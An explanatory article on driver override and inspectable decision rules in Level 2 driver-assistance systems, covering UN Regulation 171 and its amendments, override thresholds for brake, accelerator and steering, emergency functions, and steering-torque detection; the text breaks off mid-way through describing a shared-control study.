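# Driver override and inspectable decision rules in AI driver-assistance systems

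## Driver assistance, the driver and the learned driving model

A driver-assistance system continuously steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible for what the car does. The familiar form combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other traffic. Newer systems also change lanes, and some let the driver take both hands off the wheel on a motorway. The main international rules for these systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE calls such a system a Driver Control Assistance System (DCAS).

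Because the driver is responsible for the car, the driver must be able to override the system at any moment. An override is an action on the steering, brake, accelerator or transmission that temporarily takes precedence over the system, while deactivation switches the system off. Engineers, officials and investigators must also be able to find out why the system brakes or changes lane as it does. This is harder when a neural network makes the driving decisions, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than rules that an engineer wrote.

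### Who is driving

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system drives everywhere), following SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Only the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters here. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart for the public, says "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the person's role at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor". From Level 3 upwards the system drives. A person in a Level 3 car must take over when the system requests it, but at Levels 4 and 5 no such request comes.

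The levels describe assigned roles rather than actual behaviour. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes only for a moment. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) uses "driving automation system" for anything from Level 1 to Level 5, but reserves the similar term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. Under the UN rules, only an automated driving system may permit the driver to disengage from driving.

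Manufacturers are liable from Level 3 upwards, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes a retreat from that liability. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and the analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. High cost and weak demand also contributed to the retreat. Both firms are introducing more capable Level 2 systems, in which the driver remains responsible.

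Regulators have expanded what Level 2 systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) records the adoption of the first revision of Regulation 171, which allows system-initiated manoeuvres, such as a lane change that begins without the driver's command or confirmation, and lets systems skip some requests to put hands on the wheel. A second revision, covering such manoeuvres away from highways, went forward in January 2026 for a vote that June. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's representative objected that the extensions may bring assistance too close to automated driving, and China's asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added uses and did not repair safety deficiencies, which did not directly address China's question. The same UN forum approved separate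 global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### One second of assisted driving

If a car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the car 75 metres ahead is travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by five metres each second.

Within that second the software repeats a chain of steps many times. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the classic version into perception, localisation, planning and control. Cameras, radar and sometimes laser scanners supply raw data. Perception turns the data into objects, such as a car in the same lane, 75 metres away, moving at 25 metres per second. Localisation fixes the car's own position on the road. Prediction then estimates where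 the other car will be over the next few seconds. Many engineers treat prediction as a separate step, while others include it in planning. Planning selects a path and a speed. Control converts these into commands for the actuators, the motors and valves that turn the wheels and apply the brakes.

The driver acts on this chain at both ends. Before planning, the driver sets a maximum speed and commands a lane change or confirms one that the system has proposed. At the end of the chain, the driver can operate the same steering and brakes that the control software is commanding, and logic called arbitration determines which prevails. This second input bypasses the planner, which is important because an override that had to pass through the planner would be least dependable when the planner was at fault.

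The system also shows the driver its state and checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

### Three ways to respond to a slower car

What happens in the planning step depends on how the maker built it. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

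The oldest method is a decision rule, which states a condition and the action that follows from it. For example, when the gap to a slower car falls to two seconds' travel, the system brakes at 1.25 m/s² until the speeds match. At 30 metres per second, that gap is 60 metres. If the car ahead is doing 25 metres per second, braking takes four seconds and uses up 10 metres of the gap, leaving 50 metres, which is two seconds' travel at the new speed. A reviewer can check this on paper, without driving a car, and can also find where the rule fails. If the car ahead is doing only 15 metres per second, the same braking needs 90 metres of gap but only 60 are available, so the rule needs a second clause for large speed differences.

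A second kind of planner generates many candidate paths, discards those that come too close to something, and selects the one with the lowest score on a cost function that engineers wrote. Suppose the cost is

J = Δv + w·L

where Δv is the speed lost against the driver's set speed, in metres per second, L is 1 if the path changes lane and 0 if it does not, and w is the price of a lane change. Staying behind the slower car costs 5. With w at 4, changing lane costs 4 and is the better choice; with w at 6, the car stays where it is. No engineer wrote "overtake when the car ahead is more than 4 metres per second slower", yet that threshold follows from the formula and anyone who has the formula can derive it. A real cost function has many more terms, and their interplay is far harder to work out by hand. The terms and the parameters, the numbers that set how much each one counts, are still there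 to read.

The third kind is the end-to-end model, one trained network that turns sensor data into a path or a control command. Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, a network that in 1988 used camera images and a laser range finder to produce control commands for following a road. Such a model may well brake behind the slower car just as smoothly as the rule does, because the drivers in its training data did. But it need not contain a two-second threshold or a penalty for changing lanes. It contains weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and no single weight corresponds to "gap". A tester can measure the distance the car keeps in a thousand simulated variations, but must infer what it would do in other cases.

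Developers have reasons to choose a single trained system over a chain of separate modules. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that errors in a modular system pass from one step to the next and accumulate, whereas a single trained system avoids losing information between steps and can share computation. The same survey credits the modular design with being easier to explain and debug. But modular systems commonly use neural networks for perception, so even they are not fully inspectable. A rule to stay two seconds behind the car ahead is easy to understand, but it does nothing if the perception network fails to detect that car.

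This difference matters under the UN rules, which allow a system that asks the driver to confirm a lane change to propose one only for "a justifiable reason", and to begin it only if that reason still exists. The cost function's reason is the difference between a cost of 5 and a cost of 4, but with an end-to-end model somebody has to establish what the reason was, or whether the term applies at all.

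Neither the SAE level nor the approval mark on a car identifies the kind of planner inside. The mark gives a country number, the regulation and an approval number, and UNECE describes its requirements as technologically neutral. Regulators seem to expect learned models in the cars submitted for approval. A draft amendment of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies how testing should deal with the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms. Repeatability matters because one successful run proves less if two runs that look identical to the tester can end differently.

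### What the driver can catch, and what a reviewer can

Driver override may not be sufficient on its own. Even if the driver can always take over, the basis for the planner's decisions may concern people other than its maker.

Suppose the car ahead in the motorway example is stationary. The driver has seen the system brake for traffic hundreds of times and expects it to do so again, but realises at 60 metres that it will not. At 30 metres per second, impact is two seconds away. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 56 metres to stop the car, which leaves less than four metres, or roughly an eighth of a second, to move a foot to the pedal. No driver can do that, so the override comes too late even though it works perfectly. Emergency braking, which UNECE requires on every car with such a system, may prevent the crash or make it less severe. However, SAE International notes that a driving automation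 system may share hardware and software with other systems in the vehicle, so emergency braking is not always an independent backup.

Drivers can also be expected to wait too long before overriding the system. UNECE warns in its introduction to the regulation that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it. Improving the planner therefore makes its remaining faults rarer but harder for the driver to catch, so somebody has to find them before the car goes on sale.

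Review is not enough on its own either. UNECE accepts that these systems "are not designed to handle each and every situation", and that they may not be able to comply fully with traffic rules because the rules vary so much between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Makers must state the system boundaries, which are the limits within which they designed the system to assist, and must list any boundaries that the system cannot itself detect. The driver may be the only one able to detect those.

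The two demands also depend on each other. Testers can check some of UNECE's requirements by watching the car perform. UNECE words others as "the system shall be designed to", a phrase it keeps for requirements that are easier to verify by examining the design, for example by analysing control strategies. One of these covers controllability, the likelihood that harm can still be avoided once a hazard has arisen. It requires the maker to design the system so that its actions stay manageable given the driver's reaction time. The assurance that a driver can override in time therefore rests partly on someone having examined how the system works.

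Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, object to any long-term reliance on the driver. They doubt that someone can reasonably be expected to take the wheel at any given moment, and they want responsibility to be traceable to a person in the chain, who might be the designer. They are discussing more highly automated cars, and they argue from a framework, not from crash data. Their doubt still applies to a hands-free Level 2 system, where the person at the wheel is legally the driver but has an experience closer to a passenger's.

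### What each of them needs to know

The driver needs little information but needs it quickly: whether the system is assisting, whether it is about to do something, and whether to act now. UNECE therefore requires the system to inform the driver when it detects an approaching boundary, and to notify the driver at once when it detects that the car has crossed one. At 30 metres per second, an explanation of why the planner preferred one path to another would distract the driver.

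Specialists have time for detail, and a simple signal does not help them. The maker's safety engineers work before release and need the rule's conditions and parameters so they can look for cases that break it, such as a car that needs 90 metres to brake but has only a 60-metre gap. Approval authorities certify a vehicle type before sale. They did not build the system, so they depend on information the maker provides. Under Regulation 171, this includes the system's detection capabilities, its boundaries and its design for controllability. The authorities also run tests on tracks and public roads.

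Accident investigators work backwards from a single event to find out whether perception had detected the other car, what the planner then selected and why, and when the driver touched the brake. Calvert and colleagues warn that it is difficult to establish who or what was at fault if complex self-learning algorithms have become a black box. If the car follows a written rule, an investigator who has the recorded inputs can work out what the car should have done and compare it with what it did. An investigator can also replay the inputs through an end-to-end model, and perhaps get the same braking, but still not know what caused it.

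## What the driver must be able to override

Clause 5.1.4 of UNECE Regulation 171 requires that the driver be able to override the system safely or deactivate it at any time. A driver who steers around a pothole wants assistance again a second later, so the system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority (5.5.3.4.1). The driver must also be able to switch the system off at any moment, for example after losing trust in it (5.5.3.3.1). The car may not then change to another mode that keeps steering or holding speed, such as ordinary cruise control.

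### Control by control

The detailed clauses set different rules for the brake, accelerator and steering. The first revision (the 01 series of amendments) changes some of these clauses but keeps their numbering (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

| Driver's action | Original text (2024) | 01 series (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system (5.5.3.4.1.1) | Speed assistance stops until the driver takes a separate action | The same after hard braking, but the system may resume by itself after milder braking |
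| Uses any brake to hold the car still (5.5.3.4.1.2) | Overrides speed assistance | Unchanged |
| Accelerates harder than the system (5.5.3.4.1.3) | Overrides speed assistance, which then resumes | Unchanged |
| Steers (5.5.3.4.1.4) | Overrides steering assistance, with an effort of at most 50 newtons | Also ends a manoeuvre in progress, unless the driver is steering with it or making a small correction |

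UNECE gives no reasons for these differences, but most of them follow from what drivers use each control for.

A driver who brakes harder than the system has probably seen something it missed, or judged the same thing to be more dangerous. If the system resumed control of the speed as soon as the driver released the brake, it could accelerate towards the hazard. The original text therefore requires the system to wait for a separate action, such as pressing a button. But a driver who taps the brake and forgets to press the button may believe that the system is still keeping its distance from the car ahead.

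Under the 01 series, the system may resume without being asked after braking that cuts speed by up to 30 km/h in two seconds. That is an average deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², a little below the 5 m/s² that UNECE uses elsewhere to define an imminent collision. Suppose a driver doing 108 km/h brakes to 90 because a van ahead is wandering in its lane. Under the original text, the driver then controls the speed. Under the 01 series, the car may accelerate gently back towards 108, and so towards the van, unless it is already too close. This is more convenient for the driver, but it lets the system undo a deliberate choice. Even after harder braking, the 01 series lets the system control speed to avoid getting too close to other road users.

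A driver cannot soften braking that seems unnecessary by pressing the brake pedal more lightly than the system is braking, but can do so by pressing the accelerator. Drivers press it to get past a hesitation or to finish overtaking, and they usually no longer need to override the system when they lift their foot, so assistance returns without a button press. But if the system has braked for an obstacle that does not exist, it may brake again as soon as the driver releases the accelerator. A driver who keeps having to correct the same mistake should switch the system off.

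For steering, UNECE gives the driver's input priority, regardless of whether it is stronger than the system's. When two braking commands conflict, the harder one is usually safer, but there is no similar rule for choosing between left and right. The limit of 50 newtons is roughly the weight of five kilograms. Carmakers had wanted numerical limits like this for years. In 2016 their international association, OICA, asked for objective thresholds to replace draft wording about "excessive intervention" in the older steering rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016).

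UNECE's definition of an override also includes the transmission, but no clause sets a threshold for it. The designer has to decide what happens when a driver selects neutral at speed, guided only by the general rule that the driver has priority.

Overriding one control can also cause a problem with another. The system must not assist above the highest speed limit of the country it is in. If a driver whose hands are off the wheel accelerates past that limit, the steering assistance would have to stop with nobody holding the wheel. The manufacturer must plan for this, and UNECE gives the example of a system that keeps steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

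The 01 series adds a different kind of override for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. The system must announce the manoeuvre and give the driver enough time to reject it by an easily accessible means. If the driver rejects it, the system may not start the same manoeuvre unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. This rejection is a weaker override than steering because it has to pass through the planner. If the car starts the manoeuvre anyway, the driver can still override it by steering.

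### The duty of control

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times (Article 8), and requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances (Article 13). Once cars began to brake and steer by themselves, one could argue that drivers who used them were breaching the treaty.

Governments settled the question by adding a paragraph, Article 8(5bis), which took effect in 2016. It accepts a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if the system meets the relevant international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

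The treaty therefore does not require every function in a car to yield to the driver. For a function covered by a UN regulation, that regulation sets the details of override and can allow the function to resist the driver for a good reason. The driver's right to override at any time under Regulation 171 comes from the regulation's own text, which is in line with the steering rules that preceded it. An amendment could weaken that right, so the regulation's amendment history matters.

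### How Regulation 171 grew

"Driver override" was added late in the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2023) lists an October 2023 proposal from Norway to define the term, less than a year before the regulation took effect on 22 September 2024. The original text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left empty the clauses that would have governed them. Governments later removed those mentions to prevent misreading. GlobalAutoRegs records that 41 of the 61 parties that apply the regulation were present, and all 41 voted in favour.

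The 01 series filled the gap and became binding on 26 September 2025, after no party objected for six months, according to the United Nations (2025). It allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on highways, and not within seven seconds of a request for the driver to look at the road.

The European Transport Safety Council had already objected, in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, that the car would change lanes without the driver's input or confirmation while the driver stayed responsible for any crash. The right to reject a manoeuvre partly answers this objection, since it gives the driver a chance to prevent a crash they would be blamed for. But it helps only if the driver notices the announcement and can judge the manoeuvre in time.

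The 02 series extends system-initiated manoeuvres to other roads and revises the rules on hands-off driving. The committee of countries that apply the UN regulations adopted it in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). If the same six-month period for objections applies, it cannot become binding before December 2026. A late change to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added 1 September 2029 as a date for no longer accepting certain type approvals. Cars approved under different versions will therefore share the road for years, and may respond differently when the driver taps the brake.

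Norway's reservation about assistance coming too close to automated driving is relevant to override because drivers with their hands off the wheel keep the same legal right to override but find it harder to use. The 50-newton limit is the same wherever their hands are, but drivers with their hands in their lap must first reach for the wheel, and at 30 metres per second the car travels 15 metres in each half-second of delay.

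China's representative also asked about safety evidence, specifically whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys, or collected feedback, before adopting the amendments. Norway's representative asked something similar. The task force chair replied that each revision only added uses. That explains why the amendments came so often, but a new use can be unsafe even if the old ones were fine. The chair of the parent working group addressed the question more directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, he recalled that any regulation from the group should improve safety, and said that safety data from all delegations would be welcome.

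The same disagreement returned in May 2026 over "highway-like roads". The proposed definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs, requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no level crossings or junctions. A draft supplement would allow hands-off driving on such roads at up to 130 km/h. China's expert objected that the concept did not fit his country's road classification, and Norway's asked what the safety benefit was. The working group still sent the supplement to a vote in November 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* shows. The task force has paused its work until it receives concrete proposals and feedback from practice.

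### China and the United States

China follows these debates closely but writes its own rules. Its mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, has been approved but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. The standard sorts them into basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted types, and requires track tests, road trials and document review. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) adds that it covers data recording and user training.

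*China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (Li, 2026) calls the Chinese rules stricter than international ones. The drafts support this for hands-off driving. Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* describes a 2025 draft that barred the system from steering while the driver's hands were off the wheel, at a time when the UN rules were moving toward allowing it. Under that draft, the system would disable itself for at least 30 minutes if the driver did not respond to its warnings. News18a reports a similar lockout in the April 2026 draft, for drivers who repeatedly took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

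UNECE requires a milder version of the lockout. If the car has had to stop for an unresponsive driver more than once, the maker must block the system for the rest of the drive. Both approaches take assistance away from a driver after enough misuse, but neither limits the driver's right to override it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves a vehicle type before sale. NHTSA intervenes after sale through investigations and recalls. As of 2025, the standards had no equivalent of Regulation 171, so they set no limit on the effort needed to override Level 2 steering. The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention, but it belongs to the 1949 Geneva convention, which also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles.

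American regulators still have considerable power over these systems. After a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention. But the maker decides what counts as a sufficient override, and the regulator can object only once the cars are on the road. In Europe, a reviewer can reject a car before it goes on sale if overriding the system takes 60 newtons of force on the steering wheel.

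### Emergency functions

Some functions exist because drivers react too late or not at all, so not every touch of a pedal should cancel them.

Overriding automatic emergency braking takes a clearer signal from the driver than overriding ordinary assistance. UN rules for cars let the driver interrupt it through a positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or signalling a turn. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also requires that drivers can override emergency braking, but allows them to switch it off only through a sequence of actions. It comes back on the next time the car starts. Drivers need an override because the system can make mistakes, for example by braking for a plastic bag on the road, and sudden braking endangers the car behind.

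Regulation 171 also prohibits the assistance system from suppressing emergency braking, so a driver who overrides the cruise control by pressing the accelerator does not thereby disable the emergency function. If emergency braking stops the car, the assistance system may not drive off again without the driver's input.

Emergency lane keeping steers the car back when it is about to leave its lane or the road. European rules require it to yield to the driver too, and a modest turn of the wheel is enough. The driver may be leaving the lane on purpose to avoid a cyclist whom the system has not detected. If the system resisted, it would steer the car into the cyclist. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, which reports research by the Australasian car-safety programme ANCAP, identifies a high override force as one of the features likely to give drivers a poor experience, and annoyed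 drivers may switch the function off. UNECE allows the assistance system to suppress emergency steering functions where the rules for those functions permit it, probably because two systems steering towards different paths can conflict, whereas two braking commands rarely do.

Stability control is different because the driver cannot override it by steering. It compares the direction in which the driver is steering with the way the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to bring the two together, so turning the steering wheel only changes the direction it tries to follow. Nor could a driver do the same job by hand, because one brake pedal controls all four wheels. Many cars have a switch to turn stability control off, which is useful when a car is stuck in snow and needs its wheels to spin, but it normally comes back on at the next start.

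Speed-limit assistance leaves the final choice of speed to the driver. Under Regulation 171, if the limit drops from 120 to 100 km/h, the system must lower its maximum to 100. The manufacturer may let the driver reject the change, and the driver can still override it with the accelerator. These overrides help when a camera reads the sign for an exit road and the car begins to slow on the motorway. But the driver may not set a standing margin, such as always 10 km/h above the limit. The separate speed assistance that European law requires in new cars also must not prevent the driver from going faster.

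The hardest case is the stop for a driver who does not respond to warnings. The car slows to a halt and, if it has a suitable lane-change feature, may first move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway. Clause 5.1.4 makes no exception for this stop, so a driver who wakes up can take back control. But an unconscious driver may slump against the wheel with more than 50 newtons of force or rest a foot on the accelerator. UNECE defines an override as an "action taken by the driver", which hardly describes a slump, but a force sensor registers both the same way. The system therefore needs further evidence that the driver has recovered, such as open eyes directed at the road, before it gives up control.

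### When the driver is the one in error

A conscious driver can also make the wrong input. Someone parking outside a shop may press the accelerator instead of the brake, then press harder as the car lurches forward. Under the ordinary accelerator rule, pressing harder counts as an especially clear override. If the system has correctly detected the shop window, giving the driver priority means following the worse judgement.

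However, the car can't detect why the driver is pressing the pedal. A car trapped on a railway crossing behind a closed barrier looks much like the car outside the shop, because both have an obstacle close ahead and a driver pressing hard on the accelerator. The driver on the crossing needs to break through the barrier before the train arrives. If the car blocks the acceleration, the driver, whom the law holds responsible, loses the only means of escape.

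Which argument is stronger depends on the situation, and a simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a hard press is a mistake, M the harm from obeying a mistaken press and D the harm from blocking a deliberate one. Blocking causes less expected harm when

p·M > (1 − p)·D, which means p > D / (M + D).

The following numbers are invented. Outside the shop, allowing a mistaken press might do 10 units of harm and blocking a deliberate one only 1, because the driver can usually wait. Blocking is then justified if the probability p that the press is a mistake exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. On a motorway, where a driver may be accelerating out of the path of a lorry, both errors might do 10 units of harm, and p would have to exceed 50%. Mistakes are presumably also rarer there, since drivers at speed don't switch between pedals as often as they do when parking.

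Regulators have accepted a similar exception in a separate UN regulation on pedal error, which covers systems that hold back acceleration when a stationary car faces a nearby obstacle and the driver presses the pedal hard. Even this narrow rule is a problem at the railway crossing, where the car is also stationary and near an obstacle. A designer can reduce the danger by delaying the driver's command rather than refusing it, so that a driver who releases the pedal and deliberately presses it again gets the power.

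## Detecting the driver's input and giving it priority

A driver's override reaches the car's computers as a twist in a steel rod or the movement of a pedal. Software must work out whether the driver caused it, and then how far the system should give way. For the steering, this takes five steps:

1. Sensors measure the torque in the steering column and the angle of the wheel.
2. Software estimates how much of that torque comes from the driver.
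3. It checks whether the driver's torque stays above a threshold for long enough to count.
4. The system reduces its own steering command.
5. Once the driver eases off, the system either resumes or waits for a request.

An accelerator pedal normally moves only when somebody presses it, so a position sensor is almost enough to detect the driver's input. Input at the brake pedal can be harder to detect, because in some cars the pedal sinks when the system brakes. The steering wheel is the hardest, because the driver, the steering motor and the road all act on the same column.

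### Separating the driver from the motor and the road

Power steering commonly contains a torsion bar, a thin steel rod that twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel. A sensor measures the twist to determine the torque. In the production car that *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) describes, this sensor sits at the base of the steering column, and the power-steering computer uses its reading to set how much the motor assists. An assistance system can use the same reading to detect an override.

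But the reading includes more than the driver's effort. If the motor swings the wheel into a bend while nobody is holding it, the wheel's inertia resists, and the bar twists as if a driver were holding back. Ignoring friction,

T_driver = T_bar + J·a

where T_bar is the measured torque, J is the wheel's moment of inertia and a is its angular acceleration. Take a wheel with an inertia of 0.04 kg·m² that accelerates at 25 rad/s². J·a is then 1 N·m, so the bar reads −1 N·m with nobody touching the wheel, and the correction brings the estimate back to zero. A pothole causes a similar error from the other end of the column, by kicking the front wheels against a steering wheel that is slow to follow.

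Engineers can also estimate the driver's torque without a torque sensor. *A Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observer for Steer-by-Wire Systems* (2025) uses a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the steering motor's movement and corrects the prediction with measurements. The filter attributes the remaining difference to the driver. In simulation, its estimate lagged by about 14 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 42 centimetres. A version with a more realistic friction model did better as the steering began to move from rest, which is when a driver's small correction begins. The method still needs trials in real cars before anyone relies on it, because friction changes with wear and temperature.

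### How hard is 50 newtons?

The legal limit on override effort is a force of 50 N at the rim of the steering wheel, but the sensor measures torque. With a rim radius of 0.185 metres, 50 N gives 50 × 0.185 = 9.25 N·m. On a smaller wheel with a radius of 0.17 metres, the driver would need 54 N to produce the same torque, which exceeds the limit.

Three sets of measurements show how this compares with ordinary steering. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) recorded the torque of drivers taking over from automation at 36 km/h. In *On the Assessment of Fitness to Drive*, Dols, Girbés-Juan and Jiménez (2021) had 26 drivers take 17 cars through a slalom and around tight circles at about 30 km/h. In *An Assessment of Human Driver Steering Capability*, Forkenbrock and Elsasser (2005) report the steering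 efforts of four experienced test drivers in violent double lane changes. The table converts all values using a radius of 0.185 metres.

| Situation | Force at the rim | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lane at 36 km/h, average (Lv and colleagues) | 2 N | 0.3 N·m |
| One half-kilogram hand resting on the side of the wheel (calculated) | 5 N | 0.9 N·m |
| Slalom and circles, lightest power steering (Dols and colleagues) | 11 N | 2.0 N·m |
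| Slalom and circles, heavier power steering (Dols and colleagues) | 26 N | 4.8 N·m |
| Legal maximum for an override | 50 N | 9.25 N·m |
| Test driver, held for about a second (Forkenbrock and Elsasser) | 103 N | 19.1 N·m |
| Test driver, momentary peak (Forkenbrock and Elsasser) | 249 N | 46.0 N·m |

Dols and colleagues report torques that are only half of their forces multiplied by their radius, so their force figures are safer to use. By those figures, the legal maximum is two to five times the force drivers needed for a slalom.

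Test drivers are a poor guide to what weaker drivers can manage. *Braking and Steering Effort Capabilities of Drivers* describes experiments in which the controls suddenly became much heavier while women were driving. In a lane change, 95% of them could deliver at least 0.023 horsepower, or about 17 watts, to the steering wheel. Power is torque multiplied by turning speed, so 17 watts against 9.25 N·m turns the wheel at about 106 degrees per second. Turning it by 45 degrees then takes 0.42 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels nearly 13 metres. Against 3 N·m, the car would travel only 4 metres during the same turn. The conversion is rough, because muscles do not deliver equal power at every speed, but it shows that a car travels further during a heavy override, even when the driver is strong enough to complete it.

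The margin is larger for braking, where the matching figure was 100 pounds of force (445 N) and drivers in Dols and colleagues' study averaged between 151 and 199 N in emergency stops from 50 km/h.

European driving licences can carry a code, 40.01, that restricts the holder to cars needing no more than a stated steering force. A driver with a limit of 30 N could drive the lighter cars in the study but be unable to override an assistance system that the manufacturer had set to require the full 50 N.

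### Where to put the threshold

Assistance drops out unintentionally if the torque threshold is too low, while a threshold that is too high forces the driver to steer against the assistance. The torque values in the table overlap. A hand resting on the rim can produce more torque than a gentle lane change, so torque alone cannot distinguish deliberate steering from unintended input.

A minimum duration helps the system ignore brief jolts from the road. Suppose it yields when the torque on the steering wheel exceeds 3 N·m (16 N at the rim) for 0.15 seconds. A pothole that produces 5 N·m for 0.05 seconds would not trigger the override, but a driver who applies 4 N·m would get control after 0.15 seconds, or 4.5 metres at motorway speed. A second threshold of 8 N·m with no waiting time would let a driver who wrenches the wheel take control immediately. With a threshold of only 1 N·m, a resting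 hand and a slight bump could end the assistance. A real designer would have to tune these invented numbers to the car.

Drivers report both errors. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, both Level 2 systems. Some had switched off the assistance by accident by putting slightly too much torque on the wheel. As for the other error, one driver described a swerve forceful enough to bend the driver's wrist and pull an arm off the armrest, though another said that a driver could stop the wheel instantly even when the car pulled it hard. The participants were recruited in online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the interviews show that these things happen but not how often.

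Some of the same drivers received warnings to hold the wheel while they were already holding it. If a car uses torque both to check for hands and to detect an override, drivers must keep their torque within a narrow range, high enough to show that their hands are on the wheel but too low to cancel the assistance. *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023) explains that torque-based detection misses hands that exert no significant force. It instead uses a capacitance sensor, which responds to touch. The designer can then set the override threshold without leaving room for the hands-on check.

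Engineers can use test logs to check whether the override threshold is too high. *Modelling the Intrusive feelings of advanced driver assistance systems* (2018) defines "interference torque", which occurs when the driver and a lane-keeping system push the wheel in opposite directions, and links it to drivers' sense of intrusion. If a log shows long stretches of opposing torque just below the threshold, drivers were probably trying to override the system and failing.

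The threshold can vary with the situation. The patent *Methods and Systems for a Unified Driver Override* claims a method that sets the threshold according to the type of assistance and the side of the car. A carmaker could use this to make steering towards a crash barrier harder than steering away from it. But the effort required would then depend on what the car has detected, so if the car mistook a shadow for a barrier, the driver would meet extra resistance for no reason.

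### Handing over at once, gradually or not entirely

How a system controls the steering wheel affects how a driver can override it. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping behaviour in production cars, distinguishes torque control from angle control. Under torque control, the motor adds its torque to the driver's. If engineers cap the motor's torque, a driver who pushes harder can overpower the motor even when the software fails to detect the override. Under angle control, the motor tries to hold a commanded angle and can push back against the driver. The driver then depends on the software to detect the override, because the wheel may hardly move until it does.

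The quickest handover removes the system's torque at once. But if the driver is pushing left with 5 N·m and the motor is pushing right with 4 N·m, the net torque is only 1 N·m to the left. Removing the motor's torque leaves the driver's full 5 N·m acting on the wheel, and the car may lurch left before the driver can relax. A gradual fade avoids the lurch but takes time. At 2.5 N·m per second, a 4 N·m push takes 1.6 seconds to disappear. A car at motorway speed travels 48 metres in that time, which is far too long for a driver swerving around debris. The designer can make the torque fade faster when the driver pushes harder.

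Lv and colleagues compared a fade at exactly that rate with a more elaborate method, using 26 drivers in a real car on a test area. In the more elaborate method, the motor first guided the driver's steering, then made only slight corrections as the driver's control improved. Drivers took about 8 seconds from the takeover request to reach stable steering with the fade, and 4.4 seconds with guidance. The difference was similar for staying in lane and changing lanes.

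This is good evidence for guiding drivers after the system asks them to take over, but weaker evidence for guiding them during an override, when they act first and already know which way to go. Guidance towards the system's path is also unhelpful if that path is why the driver is overriding the system. The experiment also excluded emergencies.

A third approach keeps both parties in control by blending their commands:

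u = α·u_driver + (1 − α)·u_system

Here u is the command that reaches the car, and α is the driver's share of authority, from 0 to 1. If the driver steers 10 degrees left and the system steers 2 degrees right, u is 4 degrees left when α is 0.5 and 8.8 degrees left when α is 0.9. The driver gets the full 10 degrees only when α is 1.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, fixed α at 0.5 for both steering and pedals, so the system supplied half of each command. Its half came from a recording of an experienced driver. Thirty-two drivers aged 22 to 34 took over in a simulator while the car ahead braked at 9.8 m/s². That car began braking one second after the takeover request in the ordinary case and at the same moment as the request in the urgent case.

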